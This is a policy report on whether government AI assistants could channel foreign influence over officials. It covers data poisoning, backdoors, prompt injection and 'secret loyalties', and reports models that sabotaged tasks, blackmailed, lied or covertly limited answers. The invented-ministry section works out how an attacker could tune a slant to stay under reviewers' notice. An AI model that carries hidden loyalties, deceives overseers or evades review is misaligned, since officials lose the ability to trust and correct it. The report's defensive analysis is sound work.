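# Government AI assistants as possible channels of foreign influence on officials

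## What a government AI assistant is made of and who controls each part

A government AI assistant is a chat program, based on a large language model, that a state provides to its officials for research, summary, drafting or advice. An official types a question or uploads a file, and it returns a summary, a draft letter or a list of arguments. Austria, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Australia and several German states have introduced them. Many governments call their assistants sovereign, although nearly all of them have parts that come from abroad. This raises the question of whether a foreign state could use an assistant to shape what another country's officials believe and decide. As of October 2026, no case has been publicly confirmed, so the evidence is indirect, and weighing it requires some knowledge of how the programs work.

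Every assistant is built on a base model, which is a general language model. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers can publish the weights without publishing the training data, which most keep secret.

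### What governments mean by "sovereign"

Sovereign AI is AI for which a state claims to control some or all of the computers, data, model and rules of use. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) defines it more strictly, as a policy of placing the development, deployment and control of models, infrastructure and data in domestic hands. Hardly any assistant that officials now use would meet that definition.

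Australia's use of the word "sovereign" is about the loosest. iTnews' *Gov quietly launches onshore instance of GPT-4o for APS* describes a "sovereign-hosted" copy of an OpenAI model for the Australian civil service, which is an American model running on machines in Australia. Austria goes a step further with GovGPT, which state secretary Alexander Pröll called secure and sovereign at its launch in July 2026. According to the government's release, OTS's *Pröll* (2026), the federal computing centre processes all questions and documents and passes none of them to third parties. The model comes from the French company Mistral AI, which has no access to the data. news.at's *Neue KI-Anwendung soll Verwaltung unterstützen* adds that the system's design lets the government change supplier later.

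The Swiss parliament's new assistant, PIA, combines domestic hosting with foreign models. The telecoms company Swisscom runs it and stores its data only in Switzerland. Neither the official announcement nor the press coverage named the models, so the journalist Adrienne Fichter asked. *Welche Sprachmodelle stecken hinter der neuen "KI" für das Bundesparlament?* (Fichter, 2026) reports that members of parliament can choose among open-weight models from Alibaba (China), Google (US) and Mistral (France).

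Switzerland also has a domestically trained model, Apertus, built by two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre. PCtipp's *Schweizer KI-Sprachmodell Apertus ist verfügbar* reports that they published its weights, training data and methods so that outsiders can retrace each step. PIA does not offer Apertus. Fichter finds this odd because Swisscom is a strategic partner of the project behind the model, though she also notes that complying with copyright somewhat reduces the model's quality.

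Others judge sovereignty by how much choice a government has rather than by where the parts come from. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), written for the Tony Blair Institute, defines sovereignty as the ability to make deliberate choices within a system that no state can own entirely. By its figures, the United States hosts around 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Digital sovereignty and large language models in federal administration*, a study of German federal practice, lists interchangeability, design flexibility and vendor independence as the goals. On this view Austria does well, because it can drop Mistral. But being able to change supplier only helps against a slanted model if somebody notices the slant.

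*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), is the most systematic review of what companies sell as AI sovereignty. It covers public announcements of the flagship sovereignty programmes of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, as well as a looser selection of smaller firms around the world. It counts 25 countries with an Nvidia "AI factory", a ready-designed data centre for AI, and 18 national initiatives under the label OpenAI for Countries by June 2026.

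Meinhardt and colleagues sort the cloud companies' offers into three tiers. In the first, the American company owns and runs the cloud and adds technical controls, such as encryption keys that the customer holds. Microsoft and Amazon also promise to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues read these promises as an admission that the controls do not remove American jurisdiction. In the second, a local firm operates the American technology in order to block foreign demands for data. The French group Thales, for example, operates Google's technology through a company it majority-owns. The third is a separate installation cut off from the supplier's global network and sometimes from the internet.

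Their main finding is that these products "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the companies selling them. OpenAI's offer gives a country local access and some adaptation to its language and needs, but no way to inspect or modify the underlying system. The smaller firms all depended notably on foreign chips, cloud partnerships or models too. Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), an interview with co-author James Landay, compares the lock-in to the trouble of changing cable companies, but with a country's whole AI infrastructure at stake.

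The survey relies on announcements by companies and their partners, and nobody inspected an installation. Its five large suppliers are all American, so it is a poor guide to Chinese offers. The brief discloses that HAI has taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that Landay consults for Google. The central finding is more credible because it is unwelcome to those sponsors. The advice that governments will have to accept some dependence on American providers suits the sponsors better and deserves more suspicion.

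For influence, the larger limitation of these products is that none of the three cloud tiers addresses what a model learned before it was installed. The tiers address where data are stored, who can demand them and who can switch the machines off. Running a slanted model at a secure site with no internet connection does not remove the slant.

### One question on its way to a minister

Suppose an official in a transport ministry has until four o'clock to write a one-page note on whether to exclude a foreign manufacturer's signalling equipment from a railway tender. She types her question into the ministry's AI assistant.

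An official first sees the interface, the page with the text box. The ministry or its contractor designs it, and so decides which models are on offer, which one is the default, and whether sources appear beside the answer. In PIA, users pick the model themselves, so of two colleagues with the same question, one may consult a Chinese model and the other an American one without giving the choice much thought.

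The software adds a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, before an official's question reaches the model. These might tell the model to write in the style of the civil service or to decline certain topics. The ministry or contractor normally writes them, but a company that runs the model on its own computers could add others that the ministry never sees. Operators may also filter what goes into and out of the model; the parliamentary services say Swisscom has built some "guardrails" into PIA.

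Small differences in this surrounding text can matter a lot. The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch ran automated tests with the kind of prompts it expected German officials to write, changing one detail at a time. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes one case in which the only change was whether the text was meant for a Social Democrat or a Christian Democrat politician. The model changed its verdict on which policy the evidence most strongly supported, even though the prompt asked repeatedly for an evidence-based answer. Other swaps of the same sort had no such effect, and AlgorithmWatch calls the tests small-scale. Still, they show that whoever controls a few words around the question can sometimes change the conclusion without altering the model.

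The next part is retrieval, in which the software fetches documents or web pages for the model to read before it answers. Berlin's assistant BärGPT searches a store of official documents selected by its operators (CityLAB Berlin, 2025). PIA currently cannot do broad research on the internet and mainly works on the committee papers that members give it. With a closed store, only the people who choose or write the documents can change what the model retrieves. If an assistant searches the open web, anyone who can publish a page can influence what it retrieves. The manufacturer's press office might supply half of what the model reads about signalling equipment. An outside author can also attempt a prompt injection, which is text in a document or web page that the model treats as an instruction, such as "describe this company as reliable".

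The model then takes in the system prompt, the question and the documents together and produces an answer. This is where the developer has the most power and the ministry sees the least of it, because the developer chose the training text and decided which kinds of answer to reward. Data poisoning means placing material in the training data to change how the finished model behaves, and even an outsider can try it by publishing text that the developer later collects. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, such as the manufacturer's name appearing in the question. Researchers use the term "secret loyalty" for an undisclosed tendency, deliberately given to a model, to advance a particular actor's interests, with or without a trigger.

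The ministry may have some control over the model's weights through fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a base model to a task, a language or an institution. Austria commissioned preparatory research on such choices. OFAI's *New Project on the Scientific Preparation of a Federal Large-Scale Language Model* (2025) lists three options: training a base model, fine-tuning someone else's, and building a retrieval system on top of one. Each option shifts some control to the state, but their costs differ greatly. If a contractor does the fine-tuning, it becomes another party that could tamper with the model. Neither Swisscom nor the parliamentary services currently do any fine-tuning for PIA.

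Who can change the model depends on where it runs. If the developer or a cloud company serves it, they can replace or adjust it at any time, and the ministry may not notice. A downloaded set of weights stays the same until whoever runs the server changes it. The supplier state, meaning the state whose law and government reach the company that makes a component, can act only through that company. It can do so at any time if the model is hosted, but only before release if the weights are downloaded.

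The answer finally appears on an official's screen, and civil servants are the last people who can change it. The official may check it against other sources, rewrite it or paste it into her note. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias. It includes both accepting wrong statements and failing to notice omissions, which are harder to guard against because there is nothing on the page to check. Her note goes to her director and then to the minister. AlgorithmWatch, drawing on the Institute for Government, a British think tank, warns that when answers are passed up like this, there may be nobody along the way who asks why some considerations outrank others.

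### Two assistants taken apart

Switzerland's federal administration has its own GovGPT, unrelated to the Austrian program of the same name. It runs in-house and is built on Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta. In *Bundesrat experimentiert mit eigener KI* (2025), a comment on a newspaper report, C4DT, a research centre at the Lausanne university EPFL, welcomed the local operation but objected to the model. Meta has not published Llama's training data, and C4DT doubted that it was wise to use an American product in the political climate of the time when European ones existed. AlgorithmWatch also says GovGPT is based on Llama, and notes that Swiss media mention it repeatedly but official government websites do not. C4DT's description dates from March 2025, and the model may have changed since.

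The Swiss state holds the servers, the interface, the system prompt and the documents. Meta cannot read the questions or withdraw a file the Swiss already have. The only foreign part left is whatever Meta put into the weights, knowingly or not. The Swiss can test how the model answers but cannot trace an odd answer back to the texts that caused it.

The British government's Redbox divided control differently. AlgorithmWatch describes it as a "wrapper" that the consultancy Accenture helped to develop around OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude. A wrapper is the outer software, which includes the interface, the instructions and the handling of documents. Britain could shape all of that, for example by having answers laid out as Cabinet notes. The models that wrote the answers belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, American companies that do not hand over the weights of their main models. By October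 2025 the government was winding Redbox down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become freely available to many departments. The Cabinet Office turned to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice made a deal with OpenAI for ChatGPT. Departments that moved to these products also gave up much of their control over the outer software.

Neither arrangement is clearly safer. Meta and the American government have no access to GovGPT's model after delivery, but the model keeps whatever was in its weights on the day of the download and does not receive later corrections automatically. Updates could have made Redbox's models better or worse from one month to the next.

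### Spying, withdrawal, influence and error

Debates about foreign AI in government tend to mix four worries. The first is spying, where a foreign company or state reads what officials type. Fichter had heard of Swiss members of parliament uploading confidential committee papers to ChatGPT and Claude, which is a leak regardless of how good the answers are. The second is withdrawal of the service, by a company for commercial reasons or by a supplier state for political ones. The third is influence, where somebody changes the answers. The fourth is error, where the model gets things wrong without anyone intending it.

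A Swiss parliamentary motion for a sovereign assistant separately mentions leaks to foreign platforms, dependence on outsiders, and bias, according to datenrecht.ch's summary, *Motion SPK-N (25.3530)*. PIA deals well with leaks because the data stay with Swisscom. It partly addresses dependence because it offers several models whose weights are already in Switzerland. The public description of PIA includes little that would address bias beyond the choice of models and the guardrails.

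A remedy for one of these worries can leave another untouched or make it worse. A ministry that replaces an American chatbot with a Chinese model whose weights run on its own servers prevents the supplier from spying and makes it much harder for the supplier to cut off access. But it also exchanges one developer's slant for another's, and it may feel safer than it should. One risk can also increase another, because a state that reads officials' questions learns which answers would be worth changing.

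Error and influence are hard to tell apart in a single answer. If the note on signalling equipment leaves out a known security flaw, the model may have made a mistake, or someone may have deliberately caused the omission. The difference shows only over many answers, because errors without a common cause should sometimes favour the foreign manufacturer and sometimes its competitors, while influence should mostly favour one side.

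Slant is a consistent tilt of answers towards one actor's interests or views, whether intended or not, so its presence does not prove intent. Much of it probably comes from the mix of texts in the training data. In 2023 Taiwan's national academy released a trial version of a model for traditional Chinese. When asked for the date of National Day, it gave 1 October, which is the People's Republic of China's national day, not Taiwan's. The developers blamed unexpected uses and the model's tendency to make things up; Chavez thinks that training data from China probably made matters worse. A Taiwanese official could get Beijing's answer from a Taiwanese institution's model without anyone having planned it. Singapore's developers similarly complained of a "West Coast American bias" in American models.

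Some slant is partly planned and partly accidental. Chinese law requires chatbots to adhere to "core socialist" values, as Chavez notes. If a developer trains a model to satisfy that rule and a foreign parliament later downloads the weights, the state intended the slant, but for its own public. Whether this counts as foreign influence depends partly on how the term is defined. The effect on an official who reads the model's answers may be the same whether or not the state meant to reach foreign officials, and testing the answers can reveal the slant in either case. Intent matters when a government decides how to respond. It can report an accidental slant to the developer and hope for a fix, but the people behind a deliberate operation will adapt to the fix.

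### The four links from access to decision

For a foreign state to influence a decision through an assistant, four things have to happen in turn. It needs access to a component, be it the weights, the hosting, the system prompt or the documents. That access has to change an answer that an official actually receives. The changed answer has to change what somebody believes, and the changed belief has to change a decision. One can write the chance of success as a product:

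P(changed decision) = P(access) × P(changed answer, given access) × P(changed belief, given the changed answer) × P(changed decision, given the changed belief)

If each of the four probabilities were one half, a number picked for illustration, the whole chain would hold one time in sixteen. Evidence for one link is therefore weak evidence for the next. A supplier state's ability to compel a company to alter a model does not show that it has done so, and a model may give slanted answers in a laboratory test without having influenced any official.

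An attack is more likely to succeed than multiplying the probabilities of the four links suggests, for two reasons. First, the intruder may have to gain access only once, and every question officials ask after that is another chance for the remaining three links to succeed. Second, the person whose belief changes need not be the one using the assistant. The official in the transport ministry may have no view on railway signalling before or after she asks. If she pastes the answer into her note, the minister comes to believe it and may not know that an assistant was involved.

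## How researchers think foreign influence through an assistant would work

No case of foreign influence through an AI model has been confirmed, so researchers have had to reason about what somebody could hide in a model, who would gain from hiding it, and how likely others would be to notice. Much of this work began with the fear that a small group could use very advanced AI to seize power in its own country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers how this could happen. One route is an AI system that appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Forethought allowed that foreign adversaries might create such a system, but saw executives of AI companies as the greater danger. Only some of these arguments apply to government assistants, because a foreign state that wants, for example, a ministry to buy its railway equipment needs much less than a coup.

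### Bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) give the most useful classification in *AI Integrity*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They separate sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes the model serve an attacker's interests, and they divide subversion into three kinds.

The first is systematic ideological bias, such as a general sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party. Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least worrying, because an evaluator can find it by asking a model many politically sensitive questions. The second is the backdoor, which testers will miss unless they include the condition that triggers it. The third is the sophisticated secret loyalty, which needs no trigger. Such a model would look for chances to advance the attacker's interests in whatever work it was given,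 and would adapt to avoid discovery. Banerjee and Aarne rank it as the most severe long-term threat, although they judged that models at the time lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence for it.

In the transport ministry with the signalling tender, a broadly biased model would describe the manufacturer's home country too favourably in notes on many subjects. A backdoored model would write fair notes until the manufacturer's name came up. If an official who had never mentioned the manufacturer asked for help with a technical standard, a model with a sophisticated loyalty might suggest wording that only this manufacturer could meet.

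The ranking depends on how hard each kind is to detect, which assumes that somebody is looking. Banerjee and Aarne say the main obstacle to catching bias is institutional, and they want the US government to hire staff and write procurement rules to overcome it. Even an easily detectable bias could still go unnoticed in a small country without evaluators. Tests that ask about politically sensitive topics may also miss a bias on railway signalling. Removing a bias is harder than finding one. Banerjee and Aarne note that developers struggle to trace a bias to particular training texts or to suppress it completely. People also disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

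The boundaries between these kinds are also blurred. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the same tampering that gives a weak model a crude bias might give a much stronger one a scheming loyalty. A ministry that tests one version of a model and finds its bias tolerable would therefore still have to test the next version.

They offer little evidence that such attacks already happen. In their one real example, a security researcher acting alone planted text that the Chinese company DeepSeek used in training, and users could then get around the model's safety limits. He showed that an outsider can change a released model, but he did not try to slant its advice.

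### How widely and how freely a loyalty operates

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call the actor whom a secretly loyal model serves its principal, and give a hostile state as one example. They place secret loyalties on two scales, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises:

- **Activation breadth** is how widely the behaviour operates. At one end the attacker defines a narrow trigger, and at the other the model continuously assesses whether a situation matters to the principal.
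- **Action space breadth** is how freely the model chooses what to do. It runs from one action fixed in advance to any action that the model judges useful.

A model at the narrow end of both scales might leave out one security flaw whenever one manufacturer's name appears. A model at the wide end of both would treat every tender, speech and staffing plan as a possible opening and work out for itself how to help its principal. Mixtures are possible too. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) describes a model that always checks for opportunities but acts on them in only one way, by dropping its usual refusals when a task would benefit the principal.

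Researchers have built narrow secret loyalties in the laboratory, as *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes, but the widest ones remain hypothetical. Those would be harder to investigate in one respect, because they have no fixed trigger to look for, as *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out.

Kwon and colleagues focus on secret loyalties and set aside overt ones, such as those a developer documents in a public specification, because public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to deal with them. By that standard, the slant that follows from China's rule on "core socialist" values is largely overt, since the rule is public. But publishing the rule does little to help a Swiss member of parliament who picks Alibaba's model from a menu and has never heard of it.

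Intent is harder to establish. Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that training may have produced this apparent loyalty by accident. A model has information about who made it, and its training data includes many stories about characters who are loyal to their creators. If accidental loyalties turn out to be common, investigators who find a loyalty will not be able to treat it as proof of tampering, so deliberate loyalties will be harder to identify.

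Suppliers can also change answers on purpose for reasons unconnected with any foreign state. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* reports that the American company Anthropic apologised on 11 June 2026 over its new model, Fable 5. The model had been giving limited answers to users whom the company suspected of trying to copy its technology, without telling them. Anthropic was protecting its own product, but a supplier's home state could ask for something similar, and companies already know how to do it.

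### The assistant as an insider

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that governments' existing rules for people who might harm them from within should also cover AI models. Their memorandum, written mainly by the safety organisation Apollo Research, reduces American definitions of insider risk to two elements. An insider has authorised access to information, networks, staff or other resources, and takes actions that can damage national security, whether deliberately or not.

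AI models increasingly have access to sensitive systems, and the US military now runs them on classified networks. In research settings, models have sabotaged tasks, attempted blackmail and lied about what they did. Most of the existing rules for vetting and monitoring staff refer to "a person" or "personnel", so these programmes may not cover the AI models that staff use.

Pistillo and colleagues worry about misalignment, where a model's goals differ from those its developers or users intended. This can happen without foreign involvement, and their evidence concerns models that went wrong on their own. They also caution that a model that misbehaves in an adversarial test may not do so in real use.

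The claim that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders goes too far for an assistant that only drafts text. Such an assistant cannot carry files out of the building, and it can do damage only through what officials do with its answers. The definition is still useful for thinking about foreign influence because it does not require intent. An assistant that repeats a falsehood from a planted web page could be an unwitting insider even if nobody had tampered with the model.

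A compromised AI model could reach far more officials than a human spy. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba while a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, held one post. Forethought observes that a few compromised systems could supply an entire AI workforce, so one tampered model could assist every official in a ministry. However, a ministry can test a model by asking it the same question ten thousand times, which a security officer could not do to a suspected spy without making them nervous or resentful.

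### What an attacker would have to get right

Banerjee names three conditions that must hold together before a secret loyalty could cause catastrophic harm.

The first is that the attacker can train the intended loyalty into the model. Banerjee imagines somebody training a model to slant its answers about the Korean peninsula towards North Korea's position. The model might instead come to favour authoritarian governments in general, which would make it easy to spot. He sees little evidence so far that such accidents will stop attackers.

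The second condition is concealment from developers and other legitimate overseers, which Banerjee considers the least certain of the three. Developers can read a model's written reasoning and keep it from using any unmonitored channel, which is closer supervision than any human agent is under. It is unclear whether this will still work on much more capable models.

The third is that the model has enough ability and a position in which to use it. Banerjee thinks any one of three abilities might be enough: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion, or control of robots and other physical systems. He calls the persuasion threshold speculative.

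These conditions are demanding because Banerjee is thinking about catastrophes such as coups. Influencing a tender requires much less. Officials already use the assistant, and it only needs to draft a plausible page that a busy official will accept. It can also crudely favour one manufacturer without understanding anybody's strategy. Concealment is the condition that applies most closely to procurement, but a slanted note is easier to conceal than a sabotaged weapon because it can pass for an ordinary mistake. Doubting that secretly loyal AI will ever stage a coup is therefore only a limited reason to doubt that a slanted assistant could affect procurement.

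A foreign intelligence service might also be unable to tamper with the model. In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because doing so took a lot of technical work. It expected automation of AI research to make this easier. Banerjee and Aarne still think states are the most likely attackers, because they have the money, the motive and a record of similar operations, and can recruit a company's employees.

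Banerjee also argues that secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than accidental hidden aims, because somebody has to put them there. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* adds that an intruder has to get past access controls and may leave traces in logs and data, and that the threat of punishment can deter him. He also has to give the model one particular goal, which developers themselves often fail to do. But unlike an accident of training, an intruder can study the defences and keep revising his work until the model passes the audits.

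Several of Banerjee's reasons for optimism apply more to the developer than to the customer. He suggests monitoring the chat logs where a human attacker would have to instruct an AI researcher, but a ministry in Vienna cannot read the internal logs of a company in Paris or San Francisco. He hopes that the procedure for planting a loyalty might reveal a way to detect it, but admits that this is a weak claim. He expects that defenders who catch an attacker once can keep the attacker out permanently, but concedes that this is less true of states, which are hard to prosecute or to keep out of a network.

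A ministry could act on Banerjee's other two reasons. A single attacker is unlikely to penetrate every AI company, so officials can put the same question to models from different developers and investigate any differences in the answers. The list of likely principals is also short. Banerjee counts about 25 that deserve priority, mostly senior officials of powerful states and heads of AI companies, and testers could check a model for loyalty to each.

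Both ideas have gaps when applied to states. A supplier state's law may apply to several companies at once, and models that learned from similar texts can share a slant that nobody deliberately introduced. Even a short list of states covers many interests, so testers who ask a model about Taiwan may learn nothing about how it treats a Chinese signalling company.

The apparent agreement among these researchers should count for less because they are a small group who read and comment on each other's drafts. Banerjee co-wrote the IAPS classification, and Kwon lists him as one of ten people who wrote a post on the secret-loyalty research agenda.

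### When influence would pay better than theft or a spy

A foreign intelligence service with access to a ministry's assistant could use it to spy on officials instead of influencing them. If a company hosts the model, the service could try to read what officials type, and it could use stolen files immediately. Altering the assistant's answers would put this source at risk, because one suspicious official could start an inquiry that also ends the spying. A recruited official has advantages over an altered model too. He can explain who in the ministry matters, report whether the plan worked, and take new instructions when the supplier state's interests change, whereas nobody can redirect a downloaded model in this way.

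Research on older forms of covert action gives further reasons for doubt. Using a case study of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) found that cyber operations trade off speed, intensity of effect and control against one another. According to Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion*, this is because attackers need time to learn how the target works and have to keep the manipulation hidden until it takes effect, or the victim will neutralise it. The theory is not settled even for hacking. Healey (2022) objected that it ignores several key factors. In reply, Maschmeyer (2022) added that cyber operations become less attractive as goals become more important and urgent.

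Influence through an assistant looks slow and hard to control by this standard. Bribery would work better for a state that needs a particular vote next month. A ministry that discovers the slant can also switch models fairly easily, although it will still have to find the decisions that the old model affected.

In *A new and better quiet option?*, Maschmeyer distinguishes manipulation, erosion and overthrow as strategies of subversion, and concludes that cyber operations can carry out only erosion. Assistants might differ from those operations, because steering what a ministry decides sounds more like manipulation. If assistants made that possible at scale, foreign services would gain a capability that hacking did not give them.

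Three circumstances seem to favour influence over the alternatives. The first is a long-term aim with no deadline, such as keeping a country's manufacturers in favour for a decade. The second is a lack of other options. A foreign service cannot read data on a sealed server, so it can only rely on a slant already in the model's weights. The third, probably the most likely at present, is a slant that takes no extra effort. A state that already makes companies shape their models for its own public gains some influence over foreign users as a by-product, without recruiting an agent or running a secret operation that could be exposed.

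### Who has a reason to look

Finding a secret loyalty requires an evaluator with access to the model and a motive to search. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) argues in *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* that in the United States the motive depends on whom the model favours. Every institution now able to evaluate the leading models belongs to the executive branch, which has good reason to look for loyalties to a foreign power or an AI company but not for loyalties to itself.

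The same executive has considerable power over the developers. FAI points to the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to 200 million dollars, and to the Commerce Department's control of export licences for chips. A company whose business depends on an official's judgement learns what the official likes to read, and could slant its model's answers without being ordered to. Small preferences in a model could then affect many offices, because their staff use the same few models and any list of policy options has to put one first.

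FAI offers no evidence that any administration has planted a loyalty in an AI model. As precedent, it cites the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts, which two courts found probably unconstitutional before the Supreme Court reversed them on procedural grounds. That case involved officials pressuring companies, but the posts were removed in public view, whereas a model would be changed in secret. FAI's proposed remedy is an evaluator that answers to Congress.

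FAI writes about American institutions, but its argument is more troubling for other countries. A model that favoured the White House would be a domestic abuse in the United States, but it would be a source of foreign influence if Swiss officials used it. If those officials relied on American evaluations, they would be trusting the one government with no motive to find the problem. The same applies to a Chinese agency's assurance about a Chinese model, or a French agency's about a Mistral model.

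### An invented ministry with 10,000 briefs

A worked example helps to show which of these uncertainties matter most. All its numbers are invented. A ministry produces 10,000 briefs a year, and officials draft 40 per cent of them, or 4,000, with an assistant. Of those, 5 per cent concern subjects on which the assistant has a slant, which makes 200 slanted drafts. Review removes the slant from most of them, but 30 per cent, or 60, get through. If 5 per cent of those 60 change a decision, the slant changes three decisions a year:

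10,000 × 0.40 × 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 3

The formula is a product, so doubling any factor doubles the result. Some factors could plausibly change more than others. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time, with the others held constant.

| Factor | Starting value | Lower value and result | Higher value and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefs drafted with the assistant | 40% | 10%: 0.75 decisions a year | 80%: 6 |
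| Drafts on affected subjects | 5% | 0.1%: 0.06 | 10%: 6 |
| Slanted drafts that survive review | 30% | 10%: 1 | 60%: 6 |
| Surviving drafts that change a decision | 5% | 1%: 0.6 | 20%: 12 |

If all four factors take their lower values, the slant changes one decision every thousand years, and if all four take their higher values, it changes 96 a year. A ministry can find the first factor in its own records. The other three are much harder to measure and account for most of the range.

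The calculation also assumes that the assistant is slanted. If the chance of that were one in a hundred, the expected number of changed decisions would fall from three a year to 0.03. The calculation gives a changed seating plan the same weight as a changed railway tender.

The factors also affect each other. A bolder slant should change more decisions when it gets past reviewers, but they will catch it more often. If only 5 per cent of the slanted drafts survived review and 20 per cent of those changed a decision, the bolder slant would change two decisions a year, fewer than the milder one.

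Reviewers may also detect the attack. In the starting case they correct 140 slanted drafts a year, and most will assume the assistant made an ordinary mistake. But if each correction has an independent 1 per cent chance of making somebody suspect the assistant, the chance of this happening at least once in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁰, or about 75 per cent. An attacker could reduce this risk by having the assistant slant drafts in fewer situations. If it slanted only 0.1 per cent of drafts, reviewers would correct about three a year, and the chance of suspicion would fall to around 3 per cent. The slant would then change only one decision in about 17 years, which is too little to shift a ministry's general outlook but might satisfy a state that cares about a single tender.

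## Past cases of compromised equipment, software and insiders

Past cases help show how long a foreign service can hide its work and how it would prefer to use a hidden advantage. The figures for the invented ministry don't cover either question. States have secretly controlled companies whose equipment other governments trusted, and have recruited officials whose job was to interpret a foreign country for their own government.

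### The secret owners of Crypto AG

Crypto AG, based in Zug, Switzerland, made encryption machines. About 120 countries bought from it between the end of the Second World War and the start of this century, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to Daily Sabah (2020). Dark Reading's *CIA's Secret Ownership of Crypto AG Enabled Extensive Espionage* also lists Iraq, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Syria and the Vatican. From June 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the company in equal shares. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) reports that representatives of the two services signed the agreement in Munich. The services then rigged the machines so that they could easily break the codes.

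The Americans had influence over the company long before they owned it. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, by two researchers who advised the journalists who later exposed the operation, traces this influence to a friendship between Boris Hagelin, the company's Swedish founder, and William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker. After the war, the United States and Britain could read most countries' secret messages, largely because most countries used Hagelin's machines. Friedman feared that a stronger new model would end this access within a few years. In 1950 he proposed paying Hagelin $700,000 to sell only machines the Americans could break.

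Friedman's superiors refused because they did not trust Hagelin, but he behaved as if they had agreed. He passed on details of his customers and even sent Friedman a nearly finished prototype of the new machine. The two sides reviewed their understanding several times during the 1950s but never put it in writing.

Besides friendship, Hagelin had a commercial reason to cooperate. The American army had large stocks of an older Hagelin machine and could ruin his sales by releasing them onto the market. Crypto Museum believes that the American codebreaking agency used this as leverage over him. Even so, in 1957, with unsold machines piling up, he secretly sold 347 of the new model to countries not supposed to have them. An unwritten understanding left no contract for a customer to find, but it could not stop a supplier from putting his own business first. Owning the company gave the agencies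 much firmer control.

Customers had little chance of discovering who the owners were. Hagelin had set up a holding company in Liechtenstein to lower his taxes, and its bearer shares belonged to whoever held the paper. A local law firm refused to discuss its clients when asked about ownership. A buyer who asked which state's law applied to Crypto AG would have been correctly told Switzerland, but that would not have revealed the owners. Governments that choose an AI supplier because it comes from a friendly or neutral country take a similar risk.

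In the 1980s the machines supplied roughly 40 per cent of all the foreign communications that American codebreakers processed. That figure comes from a classified CIA history of the operation, which is hardly a neutral source, since it also calls the operation "the intelligence coup of the century". Neither the Soviet Union nor China bought the machines, which left a large gap in the operation.

Suspicions about Crypto AG became public long before there was proof. According to the American magazine Coffee or Die, Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months on spying charges. After his release he claimed that the machines contained a backdoor, and the company fired him. The BND sold its shares in June 1994 to the CIA, which kept the company until 2018. Former intelligence officials say the CIA used the profits to buy other technology companies.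 If so, Crypto AG may not have been the only company of its kind.

In February 2020, after more than two years of work, German, American and Swiss journalists published proof from internal CIA and BND documents they had obtained. The CIA history names company executives as well as the agency's own officers, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Daily Herald. Some people inside the company therefore kept the secret for decades. This weakens the argument that too many employees would know about a tampered AI model for a company to hide it. However, outsiders can test an AI model far more easily than they could test a cipher machine.

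Examining the machines had not settled whether their weak code was the work of a spy or a poor engineer, but the documents did. If tests show that a government assistant favours one country, proof of who arranged this, and why, will probably also have to come from documents or witnesses, and could take just as long to appear.

The CIA and the BND used Crypto AG to read other governments' messages, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they altered any. Altering a telegram would have risked discovery, because a foreign minister could ask his ambassador whether he had really written it, whereas reading it left no visible change. An AI assistant's slant, by contrast, is in the text that an official reads, so she may notice it. But if she has asked for advice, there may be no original to compare it with.

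### SolarWinds and xz Utils

A foreign intelligence service can compromise trusted software without owning the company that makes it. SolarWinds, an American firm, sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their computer networks. Intruders, whom the American government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the system that SolarWinds used to assemble Orion's updates. They added their code during assembly, so the source code that the company's programmers worked on looked normal. SolarWinds then signed the finished update and sent it to customers in the spring of 2020.

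A digital signature shows that a file comes from a particular company and has not changed since the company signed it. Both were true of the Orion update. A ministry that downloads an open-weight model can similarly check that its copy matches the developer's. This check detects tampering in transit, but not anything done to the model before the developer published it.

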